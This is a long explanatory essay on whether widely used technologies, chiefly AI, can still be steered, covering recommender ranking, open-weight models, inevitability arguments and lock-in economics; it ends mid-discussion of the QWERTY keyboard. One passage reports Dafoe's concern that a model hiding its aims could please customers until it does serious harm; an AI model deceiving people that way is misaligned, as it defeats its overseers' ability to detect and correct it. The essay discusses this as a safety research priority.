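# The "genie out of the bottle" argument: whether powerful technologies can still be steered once they are in wide use

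## The argument and what "reversing" a technology can mean

The "genie out of the bottle" argument is a way of reasoning about powerful technologies, in recent years mostly about artificial intelligence (AI). It moves from the fact that a technology has spread to the claim that trying to control it is futile. People apply it to chatbots and to recommender systems, the software that chooses and orders what each user of a site or app sees. An older version concerns nuclear weapons. Written out in steps, the genie argument runs:

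1. People know how to make the technology, and many already use it.
2. Nobody can undo a technology that people know how to make and many already use.
3. So nobody can control its course any longer.

In everyday use, people often state only the second step and leave the listener to infer the third. Open Magazine's *The Genie that Doesn’t Get Rebottled* states, "Technology is not a genie that ever gets bottled back," and gives nuclear technology as its first example.

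People who reason this way want different things. Some would like to stop the technology but have given up. In September 2025 the science news site Live Science asked its readers whether AI should be allowed to surpass human intelligence. Of the 1,787 who answered, 46% wanted development to stop at once, another 30% wanted a delay until safeguards exist, and only 9% thought the benefits would outweigh the risks. Because readers chose whether to vote, the figures don't show what the wider public thinks. Yet most of those who left comments thought it was already too late even for a delay. One of their comments supplied the headline for Live Science's article on the poll, *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'*. In the Financial Times' *It's clear we won't regulate AI for safety's sake* (2026), a columnist was similarly pessimistic about global regulation, comparing the present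 course to riding at 300 miles an hour without seatbelts and adding that "there's no hope of global regulation of anything any more".

Opponents of regulation make a related argument. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025. In January 2026 David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto czar, warned that pessimism could make America lose the AI race, according to Bove (2026) in *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*. Strictly, these are claims that control would be unwise because a rival would benefit from it. They become the genie argument once someone adds that the rival will never hold back, so control is also pointless. Official opinion has also been less fixed than the rhetoric suggests. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalls Vance's line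 and describes how a new frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at a given time) had the same administration reconsidering.

One can also accept the first two steps and reject the third. In 2023, after hundreds of researchers and public figures signed a one-sentence letter on the risk of extinction from AI, the US law firm Katten responded with *The AI Genie Is Not Going Back in the Bottle*. The firm compared AI to a runaway train that nobody was managing to slow, then reviewed the bills and regulatory efforts under way in Washington.

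### Four meanings of "reversal"

The second step sounds obvious partly because "undo" is vague. Reversing a technology can mean at least four things, some much harder than others.

Uninvention is the loss of the knowledge and skill needed to make a technology. Everyone who understands the technology would have to forget it or die without teaching it, and the manuals would have to disappear too. Recall is getting back or destroying the copies that others already hold. A publisher who pulps a book destroys the unsold stock but not the copies on readers' shelves.

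Withdrawal ends the supply or use of a technology while the knowledge of it remains. Microsoft did this on a small scale in 2024 with GPT Builder, which customers used to make their own chatbots, called GPTs. According to the notice that SecurityWeek reprinted, the company would stop the creation of new GPTs on 10 July and delete all existing ones, including those made by customers, by 14 July. Redirection, finally, leaves the technology in use but changes its design, uses or pace.

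Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that the release of frontier models that fail safety standards should be "blocked or reversed". "Reversed" here most naturally means withdrawn. In the passage that Open Magazine's *Why the Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation Is Ending* quotes, he drew a comparison with airplanes, and an authority that grounds an unsafe aircraft doesn't erase the knowledge of how to build it.

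The car shows how different these meanings are. No government could uninvent it, and none has tried. But speed limits and licences govern how fast people drive and who may drive, and exhaust rules changed the car itself. The United States passed its first Clean Air Act in 1963, but carbon monoxide levels kept rising for years, and national exhaust controls reached new passenger cars only with the 1968 model year. Catalytic converters, which turn much of the poisonous part of the exhaust into less harmful gases, followed in the 1970s. These changes were late and partial, and cars still pollute and cities are still designed around them. But they redirected a technology that tens of millions of people already owned and that any competent engineer could still have built in the dirtier form.

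So the conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises alone. It follows only if we also assume, roughly, that if nobody can undo a technology, nobody can change its design, uses or pace. The car is a counterexample to that general rule, so a defender of the genie argument has to explain what makes the technology in question different. There are three main possible differences.

- Competition: any company or country that holds back loses ground to one that doesn't, so nobody holds back. Katten's version was that businesses must get on the train "or be crushed".
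- Dependence: people, firms and other technologies have arranged themselves around this one, until changing it costs more than anyone will pay.
- Uncontrolled copying: working copies are in so many hands that no authority could reach them all.

People tend to run competition, dependence and copying together. One commenter on the Live Science poll wrote that AI is "an international arms race and the knowledge is out there". The first half of that comment is about competition, and the second is about something close to copying. The three are worth separating because each would obstruct action differently. Competition weakens the will to act, dependence makes acting more disruptive, and copying leaves no one to whom a rule could be applied. Each is also a factual claim that can be true of one technology, such as the newest AI models, and false of another, such as a news feed.

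### The Collingridge dilemma

The dependence premise resembles an established academic idea, the Collingridge dilemma. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in England, described it in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) as a problem of information followed by a problem of power. Early in a technology's life, people could change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow", a phrase Genus and Stirling quote from the book in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. For example, a city planner in 1910 could have kept the streets for trams at little expense but had no reason to expect smog. By 1960 planners knew about smog, but motorways already ran throughout the city.

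The dilemma predicts that late control will be costly and slow, not that it is impossible, and the history of exhaust rules supports that prediction. Liebert and Schmidt (2010) noted in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* that the dilemma may imply pessimism about control, which may in turn support technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than society shapes it. They also observed that Collingridge was not very specific about what counts as "early" and "late". This vagueness matters because the genie argument always places its technology on the late side. Whether AI in 2026 belongs there is an open question, and the answer may differ between a chatbot that offices already rely on and a model that no one has trained yet.

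Collingridge thought people should respond to the dilemma by favouring technologies whose mistakes stay easy to correct. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers on responsible innovation have treated this idea in far less depth than the dilemma itself. An obvious worry about applying his remedy to AI is that flexible rules may arrive too late, which Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* calls the "barn door" problem. According to the same essay, most governments are working on the information half of the dilemma, setting up institutes and conferences to predict harms, while avoiding strict rules for fear of driving innovation abroad.

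### How a news feed ranks posts

Recommender systems are a good test of the missing premise, because billions of people use them and the knowledge of how to build them will not be lost. Brookings' *How do recommender systems work on digital platforms?* explains that the first social media feeds put the newest post on top, which is why people still call feeds "timelines". Most large platforms have since moved to engagement ranking, which orders items by how likely the user is to click, watch, reply or share. The social network X has published much of the code for its "For You" feed, beginning on 20 January 2026 according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*, so outsiders can see in some detail how the feed works.

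1. Candidates. The system gathers a few thousand recent posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers, the latter chosen because they resemble what this user has responded to before.
2. Predicted reactions. A model trained on past behaviour estimates, for each candidate, the probability that this particular user will like it, reply to it, share it, report it and so on. X's model makes about sixty such predictions per post.
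3. Weighted score. The system multiplies each probability by a fixed number for that reaction and adds up the results. The formula that X (2026) gives is: final score = Σ (weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ)). Reactions that suggest dislike have negative numbers.
4. Order. The system sorts the posts by score. After some adjustments, such as a discount for a second post by the same author, X's software selects 50 and shows 35, as JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* traces in the code.

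Engineers call the fixed numbers in step 3 weights, but this report uses "multipliers" because "weights" has another meaning for AI models, explained below. According to Social Media Today, X's multipliers in August 2026 included 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link and −234 for reporting the post. The example below uses invented probabilities for three candidates for one user's feed.

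| Post | Like | Reply | Copy link | Report | Score | Score if a report counts −23.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 30% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.247 | 0.268 |
| Angry political post | 5% | 10% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.157 | 0.578 |
| Guide to fixing a bicycle | 10% | 1% | 2% | 0.01% | 0.477 | 0.498 |

The political post's likely likes add 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 to its score, its replies 0.10 × 5 = 0.5 and its copied links 0.005 × 20 = 0.1, for a total of 0.625. The small chance of a report subtracts 0.002 × 234 = 0.468, leaving 0.157. The bicycle guide ranks first, the photo second and the political post last. Suppose an engineer then changes one number in a settings file, cutting the penalty for reports to a tenth, as in the right-hand column. The political post moves from last place to first, even though the posts, the user and the predictions are the same.

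JOPR points out that the multipliers on X apply to predicted probabilities for one viewer, not to counts of what other people have done. It is therefore a mistake, though a common one, to divide 234 by 0.5 and conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are so rare that without a large multiplier the prediction would have almost no effect.

Platforms often change these numbers. Facebook's 2018 formula gave a reshare 30 times the value of a like, but in 2020 the company cut the reshare multiplier to 1.5 after staff found that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, according to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Mick, who reads each release of X's code, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that X has raised the penalty for a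 predicted tap on "not interested" four times since August 2026, from −43.2 to −55.72. Users also have a little influence. On Facebook, "Show more" and "Show less" temporarily raise or lower the score of a post and others like it, according to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*.

Being able to change a ranking system does not guarantee the intended result. Narayanan thinks Facebook's 2020 correction may have backfired, because comments kept a very high multiplier and divisive posts attract comments. He thinks engineers have very little control over how their ranking affects a society. This is a serious objection to easy optimism, but it differs from the genie argument because Facebook could still change the feed. The difficulty was knowing which change to make, which is Collingridge's information problem appearing late in a technology's life instead of early.

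### Hosted and open-weight models

All of this is possible because the feed runs on the company's computers. X can change a multiplier, and every user gets the new ranking when the feed refreshes. The same is true of a hosted AI model, which runs only on its provider's machines and which users reach over the internet. The provider can retrain it, restrict it or switch it off for everybody, much as Microsoft did with GPT Builder.

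A trained AI model consists of its weights, which are numbers stored as files. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download those files and run them. X hosts its live feed, but in May 2026 it also released a small pre-trained version of its ranking model as an archive of about 3 gigabytes. If X changes the live system, the feed changes for every user. Anyone who saved the archive still has the model exactly as it was, because X cannot delete the copies on other people's computers.

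Of the three candidate premises, copying separates the two kinds of model most sharply, and this difference now matters for policy. *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* (Swanson, 2026) argues that two powerful open models from China should jolt the United States out of its fears about AI, and that competition is often the best regulation. *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (Axios, 2026) reports that officials in Washington were meanwhile considering restricting such models over alleged intellectual property theft and security risks. Such a restriction would be a withdrawal in the terms used above. It could stop American companies from offering or using the models, but it would not remove copies already downloaded.

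## The claim that competition makes technologies inevitable

Competition is the most far-reaching of the three premises because, if its defenders are right, it brings a technology into existence whatever anyone decides, while dependence and copying start only once the technology exists. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) makes the boldest recent case for this. It was written by the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, and it compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley rather than a ship's captain choosing a course. In this comparison, people can put barriers in the way, but the water still reaches the bottom.

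Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Inventions depend on earlier inventions. Nobody could build a telescope before someone had learned to grind lenses. This "tech tree" is something people discover, not something they design.
2. Once the prerequisites exist, somebody soon takes the next step. Inventors who have never heard of each other often take it at the same time.
3. Societies with no contact arrive at much the same technologies, which suggests that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem.
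4. Where a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages" and has no good substitute, attempts to prevent its development fail.

Barnett and colleagues then apply this to AI. They call the choice between AI tools that help workers and AI agents that replace them a false one, although many people hope for the tools. A vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm still needs a person in the room, whereas a factory could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. They argue that companies and countries that settle for tools will fall behind those that use agents.

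### What simultaneous discovery shows

In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently worked out how to make aluminium by dissolving its oxide in the molten mineral cryolite and passing a current through the mixture. Smelters still use the process. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran his first jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in Britain in April. On 14 February 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones.

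Simultaneous discovery is plainly common, and there is better evidence for this than three coincidences picked from a long history. Kevin Kelly's book *What Technology Wants* (2010), in the chapter *Convergence*, cites a 1974 survey in which the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,718 American academic scientists whether someone else had ever beaten them to a result. It had happened once or twice to 46% of them, and three times or more to another 16%. Kelly also cites a study by Adam Jaffe of patent disputes between near-simultaneous inventors. In 45% of the cases, both sides could prove that they had working models within six months of each other, and in 70%, within a year. Jaffe's figures are less surprising than they look, because these cases were close races to begin with.

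Simultaneous discovery implies that individual inventors are mostly replaceable. If Bell had died in 1875, Americans would still have had telephones, because Gray was working on one. But a rule binding both Bell and Gray might still have worked. Simultaneous discovery is good evidence that one company can't stop a technology by declining to build it, but much weaker evidence about what happens when everyone faces the same restriction.

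It also doesn't settle what form an invention takes. Kelly believes strongly in inevitability, but only for the general idea of an invention. Historians have counted 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison, and their bulbs differed in filament shape, wire material and current strength. Kelly thinks the electric light bulb was bound to come, but not in any particular design. He also gives an example from the Second World War, when six teams, isolated by secrecy, each found the formula for whether a nuclear chain reaction will sustain itself. Four of the teams treated it as mere theory, while two used it in their experiments, and one of those two built the bomb.

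Some technologies leave more room for choice than others. Hall and Héroult found the same process for making aluminum, down to the details, presumably because chemistry allowed few other cheap methods. Even then, countries can adopt the same invention under quite different rules. The telephone reached both Britain and the United States within a few years, but by 1912 the British Post Office ran nearly all of Britain's network, while a private company dominated America's. No one could have predicted which arrangement a country would choose just from knowing that Bell and Gray had developed the telephone almost simultaneously.

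The case for inevitability is stronger on timing. The psychologist Dean Simonton pooled several lists of inventions and discoveries, 1,546 cases in total, and counted how many had two independent discoverers, how many had three, and so on. According to Kelly, the counts followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that appears when many people each have a small chance of success. Let *m* be the average number of people who independently make a given discovery within some period. The probability that exactly *k* people make it is e^(−m) × m^k / k!. Setting *k* to zero gives an estimate of the discoveries that nobody made, which no list can contain. The table uses hypothetical values of *m*.

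| Average number of discoverers (*m*) | Nobody makes the discovery | One person does | Two or more do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% |
| 2 | 14% | 27% | 59% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% |

When *m* is 1, about a quarter of possible discoveries have two or more discoverers, and more than a third have none. So simultaneous discovery can be common even while many discoveries go unmade for a long time. When *m* is 3, few possible discoveries are missed. Simonton found that duplicate discoveries have become more frequent over the centuries, as expected if *m* has risen with the growth of research.

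But *m* depends on how many people work on a problem and on what money and equipment they have, and governments and companies decide much of that. In the table, a policy that reduced *m* from 3 to 1 would raise from 5% to 37% the share of discoveries that nobody makes in the period. Most of those would presumably be made later, so the policy would mainly delay discoveries.

### Isolated societies and unused wheels

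When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, he met a civilisation that had developed apart from his own for more than 10,000 years. Barnett and colleagues list what the Aztecs and the Spanish nevertheless had in common, including irrigated farming, street grids, currency, dyed cotton, tax officials and standing armies. They add that distant civilisations independently developed metalworking, writing and the wheel.

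The wheel was a poor example. *Technocalvinism*, a reply published the same month by Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI start-up Workshop Labs, points out that the peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys but never on carts. The Maya built raised, paved causeways, one of them more than sixty miles long, but never used wagons on them. Historians often explain this by a lack of animals to pull them. Drago replies that a handcart needs no animal, and that the Incas, who had llamas, loaded goods onto the llamas' backs.

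His llama example is weak, because Inca roads climbed mountainsides by stairways, where carts are useless. The lack of handcarts is harder to explain. Still, the toys show that Mesoamericans did invent the wheel, much as Barnett and colleagues would predict. But they didn't put it to practical use, which matters more for the genie argument because it shows that a society can know how to make something useful and leave it unused for centuries.

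Drago also mentions two rare examples of uninvention. In the second century BC, Greeks built a geared machine to track the heavens, and nobody matched it until at least the fourteenth century AD. Builders also lost the recipe for Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years. Neither loss was permanent, and modern builders had excellent concrete long before anyone worked out the Roman recipe.

Kelly offers a more systematic comparison. The archaeologist John Troeng catalogued 53 prehistoric innovations that arose independently in three regions: Africa, western Eurasia, and east Asia together with Australia. With a statistician's help, Kelly measured how closely the order of the innovations matched across regions, where a score of 1 would mean the same order everywhere. The three regions scored 0.93. Adding the Americas, where 22 of the 53 also appeared, lowered the score to 0.85.

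Those scores are high partly because Troeng included only innovations that all three regions had made, so a technology that one region developed and another never did could not lower them. Part of the order is also unavoidable, since nobody can make an axe before a blade. Kelly thinks other sequences, such as pottery always coming before metalwork, have no explanation of this kind, but people may well have learned from potters' kilns how to reach the heat that metal needs.

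The comparison of Aztecs and Spaniards has a similar flaw. In *No True Scotland*, part of a series of essays on technological history and AI, Maas warns that people tend to recognise a civilisation by its stone monuments, roads and armies. If only societies with these features are compared, it is circular to conclude that all civilisations have them. Maas would include a much wider range of societies, such as those that left less behind because they built in wood or had no central state.

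### Why rivals copy the winner

Simultaneous discovery alone can't explain convergence, because people often invent things and then ignore them. The political scientist Allan Dafoe, who now leads work on frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, proposed a cause in a 2015 paper, *On Technological Determinism*. Scholars of technology had come to use "determinism" mainly as an insult, but Dafoe thought they had rejected something true. He called his own version military-economic adaptationism.

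When a new technology appears, most groups are free to ignore it until one group adopts it and grows richer or better armed. Its neighbours then come under pressure from its armies or its cheaper goods, and they either adopt the technology too or lose land, customers and resources to that group. Either way, more of the world ends up using the technology, even if nobody wanted that. There is an old saying that technology only opens a door and doesn't force anyone to do anything. In a February 2025 podcast interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Dafoe replied that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through."

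Actual defeats can be rare because governments and companies try to foresee what a rival could do to them and adopt the technology in advance. This makes the theory plausible in peacetime, but also hard to check, since it is difficult to tell whether a government bought weapons out of fear or vanity.

Dafoe's main case is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years, the government brought gunmaking under central control and, by his account, paid gunsmiths not to make guns until the skill was gone. That overstates it, since Japanese gunsmiths kept making some matchlocks throughout the period. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the United States arrived with steamships and heavy cannon and demanded that Japan open to trade. Within fifteen years the shogunate had fallen, and the new government set out to learn all it could about Western industry.

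His other example, from the historian Thomas Hughes, is electricity. Britain kept small local power stations, which suited its preference for local government, until they became too expensive and the country built a national grid. Dafoe dates the change to the Second World War, though Parliament had voted for the grid in 1926. Competition pushed Britain towards a grid, but Parliament also put it under a public board, a political choice that the cost of electricity did not require.

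If competition selects for whatever helps a group win, it doesn't determine features that have no effect on winning, and its effects change when the rules change for everyone. A carmaker that fitted exhaust controls on its own would have borne a cost that its rivals avoided. Once the national standard applied to all carmakers, complying put none of them at a disadvantage.

### How long the long run is

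Dafoe expects the theory that competition drives technology to hold only within certain limits, or scope conditions, the most important of which is scale. Researchers who study a few inventors or one factory tend to find choices, accidents and dead ends, while those who compare whole societies over centuries tend to find trends that nobody in particular chose. Dafoe thinks both can be right. In the interview he compared them to people studying water, where those who explain ripples by wind or thrown stones laugh at someone who says that the Moon moves the sea. The Moon does move the sea, but explaining a particular ripple still requires looking for a local cause, such as a stone.

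The "long run" in this theory can last anywhere from one product cycle to many generations, depending on how close the competitors are and how quickly an advantage turns into pressure. In Japan, which was protected by the sea, it lasted about two centuries. Dafoe's interviewer suggested that a people on the Asian steppe would never have had so much time. An AI company with rivals a few months behind also lacks such protection.

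Dafoe thinks the period may be short for AI. Researchers had the basic ideas behind neural networks, the kind of software that modern AI uses, long before they had computers cheap enough to make them work. Once computing became cheap, many people could experiment, so somebody was likely to find the missing pieces. Barnett and colleagues give a similar example, estimating from Nvidia's revenue that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

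Drago draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. Google chose to publish its work on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when secrecy might have been more profitable. OpenAI began as a non-profit with a billion-dollar pledge from donors who expected no return. Drago thinks decisions like these brought advanced AI decades closer. His examples don't seem to support a figure as large as decades, since cheap computing would have drawn in other researchers anyway. But he is right that money affected the timing. A doctoral student can test a new idea on a small model but can't afford to train a frontier model, so the timing of frontier models depends on a few very large investments.

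In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) put the long-run claim in its most general form, the technological completion conjecture. It holds that, unless research and development effectively stop, people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. His reasoning does not involve competition. He expects even a neglected capability to become easier to reach as instruments and understanding improve, until reaching it takes only a tiny effort.

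The formula above shows why Bostrom's conjecture sounds plausible and how little it tells us about timing. Suppose a discovery is so neglected that *m* is only 0.1 per decade. The chance that nobody has made it is still 37% after a century, but falls below 1% after five centuries. Bostrom would expect the odds of discovery to improve faster than that, because the task gets easier. But his conjecture includes no deadline, so a delay of 200 years would not contradict it.

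Bostrom's condition concerns research and development as a whole, so halting work on a single technology would not meet it. If every other field kept advancing, the conjecture implies that someone would eventually reach the forbidden capability by another route. Bostrom allows that he could be wrong, either because some possible technology is too hard for people ever to develop or because people could develop it but never do. Permanent restraint would be an example of the second case.

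Someone can accept the whole conjecture and still reject the genie argument. Bostrom wrote that the consequences of having all these capabilities may depend on the order in which they arrive, the laws and customs around them, and the choices people make. He added that obtaining a capability doesn't mean anyone will use it.

### The claim about overwhelming advantage

The argument depends mostly on the remaining step, the fourth. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that governments have held back nuclear power and human cloning. They reply that nuclear power has substitutes, such as coal and gas, and that cloning would take decades or centuries to give anyone an advantage. Nuclear weapons and strong encryption had no substitutes and spread despite controls.

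Drago accuses the essay of weakening its opening claim that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses. By this point, the claim covers only technologies with an overwhelming advantage. He also calls this narrower claim unfalsifiable, because the only test of whether a technology's advantage was overwhelming is whether people built it.

He is right about the retreat and roughly half right about the second charge. One can judge in advance whether a technology has substitutes and how soon it would bring benefits, so the claim is testable in principle. A fair test would list the technologies that informed people at the time expected to be decisive and count how many their governments then built. An essay on restraint at Verfassungsblog, a site for debate on constitutional law, mentions several candidates that many people had thought inevitable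 but that were delayed, abandoned or never built, among them radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet internet. Barnett and colleagues offer no such count, and they chose their examples knowing how each had turned out. Maas raises a related worry about survivorship bias, the error of studying only the winners, and notes that some great states fell to rivals with less technology.

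The disagreement about AI is mainly over whether tools can substitute for agents. By Barnett and colleagues' own reasoning, a technology is easy to constrain when an alternative works about as well and costs nearly the same. Drago thinks AI built to assist people could become that alternative. He expects a large market among people who want to keep their jobs, and he expects prices to fall as sales grow, as happened with solar power. His case is weaker now because it rested partly on how poor agents were in 2025, and they have improved a great deal since. A person using a tool might still compete with agents in some kinds of work, if the combination is cheap and good enough.

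But Barnett and colleagues' most useful point for the genie argument is their concession that even when a technology cannot be forgone, "delaying or regulating its use may be possible." Delay redirects a technology by changing its pace, and regulation does so by changing its use. The concession also shows how broad the word "roughly" is, since a car with a catalytic converter is roughly the same technology as a car without one.

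Mechanize has an obvious interest in the conclusion, since it exists to automate work, and the essay ends by inviting readers to "help accelerate the inevitable" and apply for engineering jobs. Drago named his reply after John Calvin's doctrine that God has already decided who will be saved, because he thinks that believing in inevitability lets engineers feel blameless for what they build. He has a stake too, as his own company sells the alternative. An interest doesn't make an argument wrong, and Drago is mistaken to say that people who truly thought their cause inevitable would not need to do anything for it. Barnett and colleagues also think full automation would be good and want it sooner, and it is reasonable to try to speed up something one considers certain. But if bringing automation forward is worth founding a company for, then people can affect when it comes, and someone who fears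 it has just as good a reason to try to delay it.

### Where Dafoe sees room to shape AI

Dafoe thinks competitive pressure is strong, but he still works on AI safety. He is cautious about deliberately changing the order in which technologies arrive, because this requires finding two feasible paths, predicting where each leads, and pushing for one that others aren't already pursuing. Each of these steps is hard, and anyone who could reliably spot the next feasible technology could make a fortune from it.

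Dafoe also expects market demand to make some well-meant efforts unnecessary. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Researchers worried about safety helped develop it, and it made chatbots far more useful. But companies needed something like it anyway, since few customers want an assistant that ignores instructions. Dafoe guesses that without any early investment in safety, the method might have arrived about two years later.

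Dafoe concludes that safety researchers should look for problems that the market will not solve in time, such as deception. Customers soon notice when a model misreads a request, so the company has a strong incentive to fix it. But a model that hides its aims might please customers until it does serious harm. Dafoe still considers general safety work likely to be worthwhile, but he thinks an extra researcher adds most where companies have no commercial incentive to solve a problem early.

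Dafoe also sees a chance to steer technology by limiting the competition itself. If researchers learn to control AI systems only up to a certain level of capability, he argues, leading countries that could coordinate would be able to use the systems up to that level and stop there. Without coordination, even perfectly controllable systems might end up serving governments in conflict with one another. He has therefore promoted research on "cooperative AI", which includes systems that help people and states reach agreements. His theory gives no reason to expect that governments will find it easy to restrain one another in time. But it identifies rivalry as the source of the pressure, and rivalry can weaken. He notes that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era.

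Dafoe's career reflects the same division between scales. He left the Centre for the Governance of AI, the research institute he founded, to advise DeepMind's heads from inside the company, because he thinks that in a crisis a great deal depends on who is in the room and what ideas they bring. That role gives him a reason to see DeepMind as important. His move is also consistent with his theory, which was never meant to predict what one company will do in a particular year.

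## How wide use makes a technology costly to change

Some defenders of the genie argument say that once a technology is in wide use, people depend on it so much that changing it costs more than anyone will pay. Economists have described how this cost can build up. It often starts with increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more valuable to each user as more people adopt it. A telephone is more useful when more people can be reached on it, and a popular car is easier to repair than a rare one because mechanics and parts are easier to find. Increasing returns can lead to lock-in, a state in which switching to an alternative costs each user more than staying, even if the alternative would be better for everyone.

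The economist W. Brian Arthur illustrated this in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) with an island where cars arrive before any rule about which side of the road to use. At first, drivers choose either side. Then one side gets somewhat more drivers, perhaps because of where a dog ran into the road, and everybody else joins them. Nobody could have predicted which side they would settle on. Once everyone drives on the same side, a small reward for using the other would persuade no one, because it would mean driving into oncoming traffic.

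### Arthur's model of competing technologies

Arthur turned this idea into a model and published its best-known version in 1989. Two technologies, A and B, compete for people who arrive one at a time in random order. Each person picks whichever is worth more to them at that moment and keeps it for good. The numbers below follow a table that the economic historian Douglas Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, adapts from Arthur.

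Half of the people are A-fans, who value A at 10 and B at 8 before anyone has adopted either. The other half are B-fans, who value B at 10 and A at 8. Every earlier adopter of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for everybody. While the two are close, people choose their favourite, so A's lead rises and falls at random. A B-fan gives up 2 by choosing A, and each extra user in A's lead makes up 0.1 of that. The formula in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* therefore gives a threshold of 2 / 0.1 = 20 users. Once A leads by more than 20, B-fans choose A as well, and its lead can only grow.

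B would have won if adopters had arrived in a different order. A market can also lock in while it still looks evenly divided. With these numbers, lock-in takes a little over 400 adopters on average, at which point A might have about 210 users and B about 190.

Suppose that A has pulled further ahead, with 100 users against B's 50. To a B-fan, A is now worth 8 + 10 = 18 and B is worth 10 + 5 = 15, so a subsidy would have to exceed 3 to persuade that person to choose B. To an A-fan, A is worth 20 and B is worth 13, so the subsidy would have to exceed 7. For either kind of fan, the subsidy needed depends only on the size of A's lead.

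| A's lead | Subsidy that wins a B-fan for B | Subsidy that wins an A-fan for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None needed | More than 2 |
| 20 | More than 0 | More than 4 |
| 50 | More than 3 | More than 7 |
| 100 | More than 8 | More than 12 |
| 1,000 | More than 98 | More than 102 |

Rescuing B would require paying both kinds of newcomer, because if only the B-fans took the money, the A-fans would keep A's lead roughly where it was. Cutting that lead from 50 to 20 would take 30 newcomers and cost about 107. Cutting it from 100 to 20 would cost about 484.

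In this model, someone with enough money could pay to end the lock-in at any time, but the price per person rises with each new user, and the total rises faster still. This supports part of the dependence premise, since waiting makes change more expensive, but change never becomes impossible.

Arthur concluded that governments would struggle to use subsidies to keep two competing technologies, such as road and rail freight, in use together. A small subsidy to the less popular one achieves nothing, but a large one can swing the whole market and drive out the other. He also noted that the subsidy needed to shift the market does not always keep growing. If the benefits of popularity level off, both technologies can survive.

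Switching is expensive partly because the adopters Arthur describes arrive one by one and can't act together. A government can sometimes move everyone at once. In a 1955 referendum, 83% of Swedish voters chose to keep driving on the left, but parliament later decided to switch, and early on the morning of 3 September 1967 the whole country moved to the right. Sweden had to spend heavily on new road signs, rebuilt junctions and buses with doors on the other side, but it didn't have to pay any drivers to switch before the others. Standards bodies also create lock-in on purpose, for example by choosing one plug for a whole country.

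Arthur also considered a case where one technology is better overall. Technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 for every ten adopters, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. The first person chooses A, which makes it more attractive to the second, and later adopters keep choosing it for the same reason. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, whereas B would have been worth 31 after the same number. Each person sensibly chose the technology that was worth more at the time, and about the first 30 did better with A than they would have with B. But by 90 adoptions, the later adopters have lost more than the early ones gained.

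According to Puffert, the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected that such a large missed gain is also a business opportunity. Whoever owned B could sell it below cost at first and raise the price once it had caught on. Puffert replies that the owner would have to know in advance how much B was going to improve, and with a new technology people often don't. David Collingridge made much the same point about regulators.

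### The dispute over the QWERTY keyboard

Economists have debated whether markets often lock in inferior technologies mainly by using the typewriter as their example. Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, spent six years rearranging the keys of his machine to stop the typebars from jamming, and in 1873 the arms maker Remington took over the manufacturing rights. According to *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, by the economic historian Paul David (1985), there were probably no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States when the 1880s began. Other typewriters avoided jams in other ways, and one rival keyboard had a row of ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words.

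Late in that decade people began to learn touch typing, from the start on QWERTY. Offices bought the machines that trained typists knew, so new typists learned the keyboard that offices had. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, just as better engineering was removing the mechanical reason for it. Manufacturers adapted to typists because, as David stressed, a manufacturer could rearrange its keys cheaply but a typist could not easily unlearn a skill.

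David called QWERTY the "wrong system". Part of his evidence was US Navy experiments from the 1940s with a keyboard that August Dvorak designed. Typists who switched reportedly worked so much faster that they repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis attacked this evidence in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) and, for a general audience, in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). Several major libraries had failed to find the Navy report before they located a copy at an organisation called Dvorak International. According to an expert who later tested keyboards for the government, Dvorak, who owned the patent on his keyboard, had run the experiment himself. The report compared 14 typists who retrained on Dvorak's keyboard with 18 who practised on QWERTY, without showing that the groups were alike. It also measured each group's progress differently, in a way that favoured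 Dvorak.

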